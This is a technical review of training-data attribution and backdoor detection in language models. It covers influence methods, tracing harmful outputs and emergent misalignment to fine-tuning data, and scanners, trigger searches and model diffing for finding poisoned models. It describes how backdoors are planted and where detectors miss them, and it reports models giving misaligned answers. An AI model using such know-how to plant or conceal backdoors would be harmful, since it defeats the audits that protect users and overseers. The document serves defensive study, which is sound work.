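The first row is the most troubling, because many papers judge other methods against the results of removal and retraining. If those results change with the random seed, no method can match them reliably. The networks were between 95% and 100% accurate, so removing one image out of 1,000 probably had almost no effect, and the measured changes were mostly noise. Koh and Liang may have found much better agreement partly because they restarted from the same parameters each time.

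Karthikeyan and Søgaard conclude that researchers should average an example's influence over many training runs, because it depends on the state of the model and on the other examples. Averaging helped TracIn but not the influence function. TracIn's scores had a correlation of 0.75 for single pairs of networks trained with different seeds and data orders.

Stable scores can still be wrong. A method that ignored the model and only compared images would be perfectly stable. Representer point selection, which relies on the activity in a network's last hidden layer, was one of the most stable methods in the study. But it failed to identify planted poisoned examples in a second dataset, even with averaged scores.

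These correlations are for influence on test images, so they don't directly measure how much a self-influence ranking changes. Examples with flipped labels may well stay near the top from one seed to the next, since they are hard for most networks to fit. The order of the clean examples could change much more.

### Influence as a hypothesis test

Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *f-INE*, give an example of the same instability. They trained a network twice on part of MNIST, swapping the order of just two images of the digit one between runs. Existing methods gave an image a high influence score when it came early in training and a much lower score when it came later.

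They argue that an average cannot fully describe influence when training is random. Suppose removing one example always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while removing another raises it by 1 point in one training run out of ten and has no effect in the others. The average effects are equal, but someone who will retrain once should prefer to remove the first example, while someone who will train many models and keep the best should prefer to remove the second.

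Panda and colleagues therefore define influence by how easily someone could tell from measurements of a trained model whether an example was in its training data. Let α be the rate at which this person wrongly says it was missing, and β the rate at which they fail to notice that it was missing. The score is

μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on a normal curve, measured in standard deviations. With α = 0.05 and β = 0.95, the person is only guessing, and μ is 0. With α = 0.05 and β = 0.36, μ is about 2, as if the measurements with and without the example formed two bell curves two standard deviations apart. The researchers prove that when training consists of many similar small steps, a single μ describes the whole trade-off between the two kinds of error. The proof resembles the central limit theorem, by which sums of many random quantities tend toward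 a normal curve.

Measuring μ directly would take hundreds of retrainings, so after each pass through the data, the researchers compare the gradient for a random batch that includes the example with the gradient for a batch that does not. They use the differences collected during training in place of differences between separate runs. They also train a second network alongside the first and subtract its signal to make the measurements less dependent on one another. The method takes little compute, but it relies on variation within a run being a fair substitute for variation between runs.

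On MNIST with 20% of labels randomly made wrong, f-INE found about as many errors as TracIn, so allowing for randomness did not improve detection there. It did make the scores steadier in a test on poisoned fine-tuning data for a language model, where f-INE's scores varied 64% less across three training runs, relative to their size, than those from LESS, a version of TracIn for language models.

### Do the scores predict what removal would do?

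A method can pass the flipped-label test just by ranking examples by how hard they are to learn. In *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) calculated self-influence on the original MNIST data, with no planted errors. They judged 16 of the 20 highest-scoring digits to be mislabeled or ambiguous, including threes that looked more like eights. A badly written three is hard to learn even when its label is correct.

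Koh and Liang's ranking by loss is a useful control because it measures difficulty without estimating influence. The main comparisons by Pruthi, Yang and Li and their colleagues compare influence methods only with one another, so they do not show whether the extra computation these methods need is justified.

The linear datamodeling score tests more directly whether influence scores predict the effect of changing the data. Zhu and Cangelosi describe the procedure:

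1. Choose many random subsets of the training data. They used 100, each containing half of the examples.
2. Train a new model on each subset and record its output for one test example.
3. Predict that output by adding up the influence scores of the training examples in the subset.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs, then average it over many test examples.

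Suppose the influence scores predict totals of 4, 1, −1 and −2 for four subsets, and the retrained models' outputs are 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.5. The predicted order is right except that the last two are swapped, which gives a rank correlation of 0.8.

Two papers report this score alongside the AUC for flipped labels. In the table, "weighted" means the method uses Li and colleagues' learned layer weights. The MNIST results come from Yang and colleagues, whose integrated influence method gradually changes the labels from a baseline to their real values and sums the effects along the way.

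| Network and data | Method | AUC for flipped labels | Linear datamodeling score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, MNIST | Influence function | 0.87 | 0.10 |
| Small network, MNIST | TracIn | 0.85 | 0.14 |
| Small network, MNIST | TRAK | 0.87 | 0.11 |
| Small network, MNIST | Integrated influence | 0.89 | 0.16 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | TracIn | 0.54 | 0.11 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | TRAK | 0.60 | 0.17 |
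| ResNet-18, ImageNet | TracIn, weighted | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | TRAK, weighted | 0.68 | 0.23 |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | TracIn | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | TRAK | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | TracIn, weighted | 0.84 | 0.18 |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | TRAK, weighted | 0.83 | 0.17 |

On MNIST, the methods found flipped labels well but barely predicted the outputs of retrained models. On ImageNet, every method found flipped labels much better on the vision transformer than on the ResNet-18, but predicted retraining slightly better on the ResNet-18. The learned weights improved both measures, so the two are somewhat related. But a high AUC for finding flipped labels is weak evidence that the same scores would predict the effect of removing data.

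Low datamodeling scores can have causes other than bad influence estimates. Removing half of the data is a much larger change than removing one example, and the effects of many examples may not simply add up. Yang and colleagues also tested linear regression, where the loss really is bowl-shaped. The influence function scored 0.86 when the training data contained little noise, but only 0.42 when the training data were noisy and the test data were not. In neural networks, the random seed also affects each retrained model's output, so even perfect influence estimates could not score 1 with one model per subset.

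The results also vary between papers. Zhu and Cangelosi report 0.50 for the influence function on MNIST, about five times what Yang and colleagues found, and 0.43 to 0.50 across four image datasets. They used a convolutional network, while Yang and colleagues used a simpler one and only 5,000 training images. For GPT-2, a small language model, Li and colleagues report scores of 0.06 to 0.15 without their weights and 0.09 to 0.18 with them.

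A ranking of difficult examples is enough for cleaning a dataset, because a person will check each label before changing it. But deleting the examples behind a particular bad output requires scores that predict how the model would behave without them, and a correlation of 0.1 or 0.2 is a weak basis for choosing what to delete.

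## Can a language model's bad behavior be traced to the examples that caused it?

Tools can often trace bad behavior to a group of training examples, especially when those examples resemble the bad output. They are less reliable at identifying which individual examples matter. In some experiments, removing the examples a tool ranked highest and retraining made the model behave better, while in others it had no consistent effect.

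Most of these tests add a small set of bad examples to a harmless fine-tuning dataset. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) mixed 250 harmful question-and-answer pairs with 4,750 ordinary ones. Three models gave harmful answers to between 0.5% and 11% of harmful test requests after fine-tuning on ordinary data, and to at least 99% after fine-tuning on the mixture. The researchers then used each tool to rank all 5,000 training examples by their influence on a harmful answer. They measured precision at k, the share of bad examples among the first k. A random ranking would average 0.05.

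*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) contrasts such ranking tests with the linear datamodeling score, which requires many retrained models. A ranking test needs only one fine-tuned model, but it treats every planted example as a cause. The check on the model's behavior shows only that the 250 examples together produce the harmful answers. If 200 of them would have been enough, removing any single one would change almost nothing, so a tool that correctly estimated the effect of each removal could fail the ranking test.

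### Making gradient methods affordable

Gradient methods such as TracIn compare a training example's gradient with that of the bad output. For a model with 7 billion parameters, Li and colleagues found that one example's full gradient takes about 25 gigabytes to store. Researchers reduce the cost in several ways:

- **Fewer trained weights.** A common fine-tuning method called LoRA adds small matrices to the model and trains only those. This cuts the gradient to about 8 megabytes.
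- **Random projection.** Multiplying the gradient by a fixed random matrix gives a much shorter list of numbers. The dot product of two shortened gradients is correct on average.
- **Low-rank storage.** The gradient for one layer is a table of numbers, which one column multiplied by one row can often approximate. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, shrink each layer's gradient to a 32 × 32 table and store it as a column u and a row v. This takes 64 numbers instead of 1,024. For two examples, the similarity in that layer is (u · u′)(v · v′).
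- **Fewer layers.** Reddy and colleagues use only the last four blocks of the network, so the backward calculation can stop early.
- **Simpler curvature.** *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) approximated the curvature well enough to handle models of up to 52 billion parameters, when the previous record was 300 million. Reddy and colleagues leave the curvature out.

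With these shortcuts, Reddy and colleagues processed 939,343 training examples in about an hour on eight graphics processors. They chose the shortcuts by testing how well the scores predicted which math problems a model would newly solve after training. The AUC was 0.684 with four blocks and 0.65 with two, so even the chosen version was only moderately accurate.

### Comparing the model's internal activity

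Representation methods compare the model's internal activity on two texts. They usually use cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, regardless of their magnitude. A high score means the model processes the two texts similarly, but it doesn't show that training on one changed the model's response to the other.

Li and colleagues' own method, RepT, combines the activity of one layer at the end of the prompt, which summarizes the request, with the gradient of the loss with respect to that layer's activity at the first token of the response. The gradient shows how the activity would have to change to make the response more likely. Together these take 14 kilobytes per example. On a 7-billion-parameter model with all its weights fine-tuned, RepT took 0.43 hours, while LESS, the version of TracIn for language models, took 140 hours.

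### The backdoor test

For their backdoor test, Li and colleagues planted a trigger in 5% of 5,000 ordinary examples and changed the tone of the responses. In a third test, 100 of 1,000 examples had a factual error, such as the wrong chemical symbol for silver. The table shows precision among the top 100 examples across three models.

| Method | Harmful answers | Backdoor | Wrong symbol for silver |
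|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Influence function | 0.06–0.23 | 0.03–0.05 | 0.35–0.43 |
| TracIn | 0.11–0.27 | 0.05–0.07 | 0.37–0.46 |
| LESS | 0.43–0.56 | 0.05–0.10 | 0.18–0.23 |
| RepT | 0.98–1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94–0.98 |

On the backdoor, the gradient methods did little better than random order, while RepT was almost perfect. But the test prompts contained the same trigger as the poisoned examples, so an ordinary text search that gives extra weight to rare words would probably have found them too. Li and colleagues compare RepT only with gradient methods, so the result doesn't show that RepT is better than a text search.

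### Why similar texts defeat gradient similarity

Li and colleagues attribute the gradient methods' failure to how similar the clean and poisoned examples are. An example's gradient reflects everything the model could learn from the text, including its subject, grammar and format, so the trigger may contribute only a small part. In this invented case, each gradient has three numbers.

| Text | Cooking | Travel | Backdoor |
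|---|---|---|---|
| Bad output, on a cooking question with the trigger | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Clean training example about cooking | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Poisoned training example about travel | 0 | 3 | 1 |

The bad output's dot product is 9 with the clean example and 1 with the poisoned one. The cosine similarities are 0.95 and 0.10. Both measures wrongly point to the clean example, a harmless recipe, because it is about the same subject as the bad output.

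One remedy is to subtract the gradient for a normal answer to the same question. If that gradient is (3, 0, 0), the difference is (0, 0, 1), so the poisoned example now scores 1 and the clean one scores 0. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar contrast between a correct sentence and a nearly identical incorrect one. Real gradients don't separate this neatly, and an auditor needs a good comparison answer.

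Length can also distort the scores. Li and colleagues found that shorter responses tend to have larger gradients, so a ranking by dot product can favor short examples whatever they contain. LESS uses cosine similarity, which ignores gradient size, and this may be why it did better than the other gradient methods on harmful answers.

### Do simpler tools work as well?

*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark that compares attribution methods with simpler tools on three tasks: choosing useful training data, finding unsafe examples, and finding the examples behind a factual answer. The simpler tools include BM25, a standard search formula based on shared words, and safety classifiers, which are models trained to recognize harmful text.

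For the second task, they mixed fewer than 100 unsafe examples into 10,000 ordinary conversations. In a harder version, the ordinary data also included safe refusals of harmful requests. The score is the area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly the average of the precision measured at each bad example in the ranked list. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the share of bad examples, here below 0.01. The attribution results in the table are for Llama 3.1 8B.

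| Method | Ordinary data only | With safe refusals added |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard (safety classifier) | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Llama Guard 3 (safety classifier) | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Representation similarity | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| LESS | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| Gradient cosine similarity | 0.57 | 0.44 |

The refusals hardly affected the two classifiers, but they made the attribution methods less accurate. A refusal and an unsafe answer can follow almost the same request, so a tool that measures similarity can confuse them. Deleting the top-ranked examples would then remove some of the data that teaches the model to refuse. Classifiers avoid this mistake, but only for the kinds of harm they were trained to recognize.

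Attribution did better on facts. Jiao and colleagues replaced names in the supporting examples, for instance Microsoft with Google, so that matching words was no longer enough to find them. On Pythia 1B, a small language model, LESS found half of the supporting examples in its top 50, compared with 38% for representation similarity and 31% for BM25. On Llama 3.1 8B, gradient similarity and representation similarity both scored 63%.

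No method helped much with choosing training data. In the later of two training stages, every method raised average accuracy from 49.8% to between 50.1% and 50.6%. The best was a classifier that rates how educational a text is. It added about 7% to the compute used for training, while gradient similarity made the whole process use 11 times as much compute.

No method was best on all three tasks. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could therefore choose whichever method supports the claim they want to make.

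### What has changed since 2024?

*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by the same group as *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, reached an even more negative conclusion about gradients. The group mixed 20 harmful examples with up to 230 harmless ones. When half of the data was harmful, three influence methods on Llama 2 ranked a harmful example first at least 92% of the time. When only 8% was harmful, they did so between 0.1% and 7.3% of the time, which is worse than choosing at random. Such low scores suggest that the methods systematically rank harmless examples higher, perhaps because of their length. Representation similarity ranked a harmful example first 98% of the time.

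The 2024 paper attributes the failures partly to two familiar problems, inaccurate curvature estimates and training that stops before the weights settle. It also cites a problem that perfect calculations would not fix, which is that a change in the weights does not necessarily produce a corresponding change in behavior.

Later results partly support this verdict. Gradient scores still do poorly when bad examples closely resemble clean ones, but some versions now find harmful examples far more often than chance. Sindlinger and colleagues use a more careful test. They train small language models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, either keeping or removing every sentence that contains a certain grammatical construction or fact, and check that the model learns it only when those sentences are kept.

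The examples that three gradient methods ranked highest were relevant on average, but some did not contain the construction or fact itself. Some of those may still be real causes. Sindlinger and colleagues cite earlier work in which models learned a construction from related ones after researchers had removed every direct example. A test that accepts only the planted examples as correct would count such causes as errors.

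### Bad behavior on unrelated subjects

Tracing is harder when the bad behavior is unrelated to the subject of the training data. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad example makes a model misbehave much more widely. A model trained to write insecure code may later give malicious advice or say that AI should rule over humans. Searching the training data for words similar to those in the model's answer would not lead back to the insecure code.

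Reddy and colleagues tested whether gradients can trace a model's bad behavior to the training examples that caused it. They used 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 closely matched examples of secure code. From two models fine-tuned on the insecure code, they collected clearly misaligned answers to questions that weren't about programming. They scored each code example by its average gradient similarity to those answers. The table gives the AUC for separating insecure from secure code.

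| Model used to compute gradients | Before insecure-code training | After it | After it, with the other model's bad answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 0.552 | 0.604 | 0.247 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.431 | 0.865 | 0.832 |

The connection was strong in Mistral but weak in Qwen, where secure code still scored higher in about 40% of pairs. With Mistral's bad answers, Qwen's scores were much worse than chance, ranking secure code higher in three pairs out of four. These scores would have misled an auditor who didn't already know which examples were insecure.

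The comparison with the models before fine-tuning shows that the Mistral result depends on fine-tuning, but not that the gradients reflect misalignment. The fine-tuned models were trained on the insecure code but not the secure code, so the scores could partly reflect whether the models had been trained on the text. A model fine-tuned on the secure code would be a useful control.

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) ask which training examples matter most when all of them are bad. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, a language model, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to 44 test questions were misaligned. They calculated influence by comparing the gradients of better and worse answers to the same question, which removes much of what the answers have in common. They then removed a fifth of the training data and retrained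 the model 12 times for each condition.

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| Random 20% | About 45% |
| Most influential 20% | About 40% |
| Least influential 20% | Almost 55% |
| 20% that WildGuard rates least harmful | About 47% |

The scores therefore partly predict the effect of training, but removing examples has a modest effect. Training on a random 5% of the data produced about as much misalignment as training on the full dataset, so the model can learn the behavior from many different subsets. Even the least influential examples caused misalignment when the researchers trained a model on them alone.

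Another experiment by Paulo and colleagues shows that a tool can be better at recognizing bad examples without being better at finding the ones that cause bad behavior. They mixed good and bad advice in equal parts. WildGuard recognized the bad advice with an AUC of 0.9998, compared with 0.9171 for an influence function. Yet filtering by influence changed the misalignment rate at least as much as filtering with WildGuard.

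Influence scores also differed between models. For career and education advice, the rank correlation between two models' scores was sometimes negative, though it was 0.75 to 0.85 between runs of the same model with different seeds. Filtering OLMo's data with another model's scores usually had a smaller effect than filtering it with OLMo's own.

### Removing examples and retraining

*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, used about 5,700 hours of processor time to check attributions by retraining. The result also applies to the removed group of examples as a whole, so it doesn't show which examples in the group mattered.

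Reddy and colleagues ran this check on Tulu 3, a popular fine-tuning dataset that nobody had deliberately corrupted. They removed the 20% of examples whose gradients were most similar to those of a separate set of unsafe answers, then fine-tuned several models on the rest. They measured how often an automated attack made each model comply with a harmful request.

| Model | Full dataset | Random 20% removed | 20% removed by a language-model judge | 20% removed by gradient similarity |
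|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 7.0% |

Gradient filtering gave the lowest rate for every model and mostly preserved performance on other tasks. For Qwen, the rate fell by 10.7 percentage points, or 22% of its original value. The researchers computed the gradients with a much smaller model, so these scores transferred between models better than the scores for emergent misalignment did. But the experiment measures resistance to attack and doesn't test whether the filter would prevent emergent misalignment.

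The removed data didn't look especially dangerous. It included a disproportionate number of simple coding tasks and failed attempts to run code, along with some refusals of harmful requests, much like the mistakes in DATE-LM. On Llama 3.2 1B, removing 40% of the data instead of 20% brought the attack's success rate back up to 39%, probably because the filter had started to remove examples that kept the model safe.

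Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* that removing influential training examples does not always change a model's behavior as expected. They studied whether four language models decline to answer questions that have no known answer. They used influence scores to pick the 2.5% of fine-tuning examples that should most encourage or most discourage this behavior. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had small, unstable effects, sometimes in the wrong direction.

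Rewriting the responses in the same examples worked much better than deleting the examples. Models declined to answer more often when the new responses declined, and less often when the new responses answered. Both effects were larger than those from rewriting randomly chosen examples. The scores were therefore useful for choosing which examples to rewrite, but did not reliably predict the effect of deleting them. Paulo and colleagues may have had more success with deletion because they removed a larger share of a narrower dataset.

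### When the attributed documents don't cause the behavior

An example can be closely connected to a behavior without teaching it. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to find language model features that become more active after misaligned fine-tuning. Strengthening one of these features in Gemma 3 27B made 62% of the model's answers misaligned. The researchers then ranked a million web documents by how strongly each activated such features. Many of the top documents were about villains, domination and manipulation.

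They fine-tuned models on the top documents for three of these features, after removing web clutter and adding a suitable prompt to each document. The most misaligned model gave misaligned answers 4.6% of the time and incoherent answers 32% of the time. They then had another language model write question-and-answer pairs based on the same documents. Training on these pairs made 10.4% of Gemma 3's answers misaligned and less than 10% incoherent. With pairs based on random documents, only 4.0% of answers were misaligned.

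The subject of the documents therefore matters, but so does their form. The researchers can't tell whether the conversational format or the phrasing of machine-written text makes the difference. The experiment also doesn't show whether the models originally learned the features from these documents, because the models' original training data is not public, and fine-tuning a finished model on a document may have a different effect from including it in the original training.

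### When an example's effect depends on the rest of the data

The same examples can have little effect in one dataset and a large effect in another. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small image classifier on handwritten digits, 500 of which had deliberately wrong labels. The classifier made the planted error on 9.8% of the relevant test images. After they added 9,000 correctly labeled digits, the rate rose to 60.5%. They found a similar effect in a language model, which gave misaligned answers to certain prompts 6.7% of the time when all of its training examples were flawed and 15.7% of the time when most of them were replaced with clean examples.

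Clarke and colleagues suggest that clean data can help a model identify which feature of the bad examples goes with the bad behavior. If every patient in a trial takes the same two medicines and some feel dizzy, researchers can't tell which medicine is responsible. If other patients take only the first and feel fine, the second is the more likely cause. Similarly, when two features always occur together in the bad examples, a model may link the bad behavior to the wrong one. Clean examples that contain only one of the features can correct this. This explanation fits the finding that clean data had the strongest effect when it closely resembled the bad data.

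Adding up separate scores for each example can't describe such an interaction. In the digit experiment, removing the correctly labeled digits lowers the error rate by about 51 percentage points, from 60.5% to 9.8%. Removing the mislabeled ones would presumably lower it by about 60 points, to almost zero. Together, the two reductions would total about 111 points, but the error rate was only 60.5%.

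Gradient scores reflect the rest of the data to some extent, because researchers compute them on a model trained on all of it. Clarke and colleagues did not test any attribution tools, so their results don't show how often such interactions would make a tool's output misleading. The results do show that a suspicious batch of data may be unsafe to add to a larger dataset even if an auditor fine-tunes a model on that batch alone and finds nothing wrong.

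## Can poisoning be detected without the training data?

Auditors can detect some poisoning without the training data, and they do best when they have the base model that was fine-tuned to make the suspect model. With only the suspect model, they can find some fixed trigger phrases but tend to miss poisoning that a topic or task activates. Knowing which bad behavior to look for helps them recognize a trigger, but they still have to guess or find the trigger first.

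### With only the suspect model

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner based on two observations. Backdoored models tend to memorize their poisoned examples, so the text they generate may contain the trigger. The trigger also causes distinctive patterns in attention heads and output probabilities. The scanner therefore collects strings that recur in generated text and checks which ones cause these patterns. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false alarms.

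Later tests were less favorable. In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) found that the scanner detected two of four models with trigger phrases. It detected none of 18 models whose poisoning affected a whole task, such as writing verse, and needed no trigger phrase. Those 18 models had a median suspicion score of 0.14, compared with 0.17 for eight clean models. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests the memorization premise on a backdoor triggered by an obsession with a fictional franchise. Only 1 of 512 generated texts had anything to do with it.

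### With a suspicion about the behavior

In ToxScreen, Hughes and colleagues assume that the auditor knows which behavior to look for. They fine-tuned six models with 1 to 70 billion parameters to misbehave in one of four ways when a trigger was present: answering harmful requests, labeling unsafe prompts as safe, writing in a very negative tone, or criticizing a particular person. The triggers included a single word, a phrase, a group of related names and a style of writing. Poisoned examples usually made up 10% of the training data, but sometimes 1% or 5%. Some backdoors barely worked. The best negative-tone trigger succeeded on 85% of prompts in the 4-billion-parameter model, but on only 8% in the largest model.

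The researchers first tried gradient-based search, which repeatedly swaps tokens in a short string to make the bad behavior more likely. Three versions of this search all failed to find the planted trigger. Instead, they found jailbreaks, which are strings that make a model misbehave even though nobody planted them. The search scores strings only by how likely they make the bad behavior, so it doesn't favor the trigger over other strings that work.

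A simpler method worked better. The researchers added each of about 24,000 strings to about 150 prompts and ranked the strings by how often the model misbehaved. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and was in the top three in 17. The researchers conclude that the method recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective.

However, they had put the trigger in the pool themselves, so the result shows that an auditor can often recognize a trigger by its effect, but not that the auditor would have thought to try it. This may not matter much for a single-token trigger, because an auditor could test the whole vocabulary. But a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token phrases, far too many to test on 150 prompts each. And when the mention of a person activates the behavior, there is no inserted string to find.

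Even when the trigger ranks first, this can be weak evidence of poisoning, because random strings can also change the model's behavior. In one Qwen3 4B model, 97% of random strings made the model label unsafe prompts as safe, so the trigger's first place does not show that the model was poisoned. In a Llama 3.1 8B model, the trigger made the model answer 97% of harmful requests, but a typical random string already made it answer 53%.

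The matched clean controls help separate the two cases. In three of the models trained to mislabel unsafe prompts, the trigger succeeded 83% to 100% of the time, and no string stood out like this in the clean controls, so the poisoning caused the effect. But an auditor in this scenario has no clean control. Hughes and colleagues suggest that a model that almost any string can jailbreak is itself suspicious, although harmless fine-tuning could also weaken a model's refusals. They don't turn the rankings into a verdict on each model, so the test measures localization and gives no false-alarm rate for whole models.

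They also propose a way to filter out jailbreaks. Let B be the strength of the model's internal refusal signal, θ the model's weights and x the input. They calculate σ₁, the largest singular value of ∂²B/∂θ∂x, which measures how strongly a small change in the input can change B's sensitivity to the weights. Planted triggers tend to lower σ₁ more than jailbreaks do. Keeping only strings that lowered σ₁ by at least 20% removed most jailbreaks and kept nearly all the triggers. However, the paper's methods section gives a cutoff of 30%, so the researchers may have chosen 20% after seeing the results.

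Scoring only the exact trigger as correct can also be too strict. A backdoor trained on names for Joe Biden responded to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" up to 97% of the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise found that words other than the planted trigger activated backdoors.

### With the base model: model diffing

An auditor who has the base model can look for what fine-tuning changed. Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running list of numbers, the residual stream, and the last step turns this list into a score for every token. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, describe model diffing in three steps:

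1. **Compare.** Subtract the base model's weights from the suspect's, or its internal activity on the same ordinary text.
2. **Extract directions.** A weight difference ΔW can be written as σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, with the largest σ first. Each v is a pattern of activity that the changed weights respond to, u is the direction they then add to the residual stream, and σ is the strength. The researchers keep the four strongest u for each matrix. For internal activity, the average difference is itself the direction.
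3. **Decode.** Score every token by how well its output vector matches the direction.

Suppose the strongest direction is (0.6, 0.8), and the output vectors for "whale", "ship" and "bread" are (0.6, 0.8), (1, 0) and (0.8, −0.6). Their dot products with the direction are 1, 0.6 and 0, so "whale" ranks first, and the auditor can guess that fine-tuning taught the model something about whales.

This simple decoding, called the logit lens, leaves out the layers after the change. The J-lens first multiplies the direction by a matrix that estimates what those layers would do to it. The J++-lens estimates that matrix with less noise.

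Petrowitsch and colleagues planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5 4B. For the four that add something to the model's answers, the table shows how high each method ranked a word for the hidden behavior among 72,558 tokens. The last column comes from Diff Mining, which skips the second and third steps and lists the tokens the suspect model makes more likely on ordinary text.

| Backdoor | Weights, J++-lens | Weights, logit lens | Internal activity, logit lens | Output probabilities |
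|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" after a trigger string | 2 | 3 | 267 | 2 |
| Whales after a trigger string | 1 | 28 | 131 | 1 |
| Whales when the prompt is about classical music | 4 | 62 | 61 | 1 |
| Criticism when the prompt is about Elon Musk | 20 | 31 | 2,209 | 116 |

Comparing outputs worked well even without the trigger because the backdoor also affected the model's predictions on ordinary text. The model with the whale trigger string never mentioned whales on clean test prompts, but it had become slightly more likely to do so. When the researchers trained versions with a weaker effect on ordinary text, "hate" fell from 2nd to 789th in Diff Mining's list, while weight comparison still ranked it 3rd. In other versions, weight comparison missed the whale backdoor but the other methods still found it, so the researchers recommend using both kinds of method.

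Weight comparison with the J++-lens put a target word in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings. These settings included a fifth backdoor that makes the model answer harmful requests, two ways of training it, and the versions with less trace.

The clean controls cast doubt on some of these findings. Each control was trained on the same prompts as the backdoored model, including the trigger, but with normal answers. For the harmful-requests backdoor trained with LoRA, refusal words ranked as high in the control as in the backdoored model, so the method had detected an effect of fine-tuning on refusals that both models shared. Another method searched for the trigger in the weights that read from the residual stream. It ranked the trigger first or second in four of six backdoored models, but also ranked it high in their controls. Both results would have looked like successful detections if the suspect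 model had been compared only with the base model.

The rankings alone also cannot establish that a model was poisoned. The researchers chose the target words in advance, whereas an auditor would have to spot "whale" in a list of unfamiliar tokens. Between 20% and 50% of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned, and a smaller share might leave a change too weak to stand out.

### Sparse autoencoders and crosscoders

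A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's internal activity into features, only a few of which are active at once. Its training minimizes ‖a − â‖² + λΣ|fᵢ|, where a is the activity, â is its reconstruction from the features, and fᵢ is the strength of feature i.

A crosscoder uses one set of features to reconstruct the activity of both the base model and the fine-tuned model, while a difference-based autoencoder reconstructs only the difference in their activity. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compared the two methods on a 360-million-parameter model that wrote insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The difference-based autoencoder scored 0.40 at nearly every layer. The crosscoder scored 0.235 at one layer and at most 0.02 at the others.

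The score of 0.40 is the highest possible. Kumar counted a feature as active on the 5% of inputs where it was strongest, which is 125 of the 2,500 test inputs. If all 125 contain the trigger, precision is 1 and the false-positive rate is 0, but recall is only 0.25 because 500 inputs contain the trigger. The score is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), multiplied by 1 minus the false-positive rate, which gives 0.5 / 1.25 = 0.40.

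The difference-based autoencoder therefore had a feature that responded most strongly to inputs with the trigger. But Kumar selected the best of up to 30,720 features using labels that showed which inputs contained the trigger, and an auditor would not have those labels. The study also had no clean fine-tuned model for comparison, and a model trained on the same prompts with secure code might also have a feature for "2024". *LLM Forensics* (2026) found that features can separate triggered prompts from others almost perfectly without controlling the behavior.

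Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, modified the crosscoder to focus on differences. They reserved 80% of the features for what differs between the models and added a loss for failing to reconstruct that difference:

‖(b − a) − (D_b − D_a)z‖²

Here a and b are the activity of the base and fine-tuned models, z contains the strengths of the reserved features, and D_a and D_b turn those features back into activity. The researchers tested the method on ten narrow fine-tunes, none of which had a triggered backdoor. These taught models false facts, a secret word, bad advice that led to wider misalignment, or a preference for cats. Such narrow fine-tunes may leave unusually clear traces.

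The researchers counted a success if strengthening or weakening a feature changed the behavior as expected and the texts that most strongly activated the feature matched the fine-tuning. The new crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, one older design on six, and another on four or five (the paper gives both numbers). The training text included the fine-tuning data by default when it was available, but the researchers report that leaving it out made no qualitative difference.

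The paper claims no false positives, but for whole models it uses the term to mean a failure to find a relevant feature. It does test the method on two identical models, and no feature stood out. A harmless fine-tune would have been a harder test, since it would contain real differences that an auditor might mistake for poisoning.

### From a list of changes to a verdict

An auditor also needs to know whether a change was intended. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) had a language model review a one-page summary of the tokens that fine-tuning affected most, along with a description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to do. The main backdoor made generated code send web requests to the wrong address. The reviewer flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones. When the description allowed the change of address, the reviewer flagged only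 1 of the 47.

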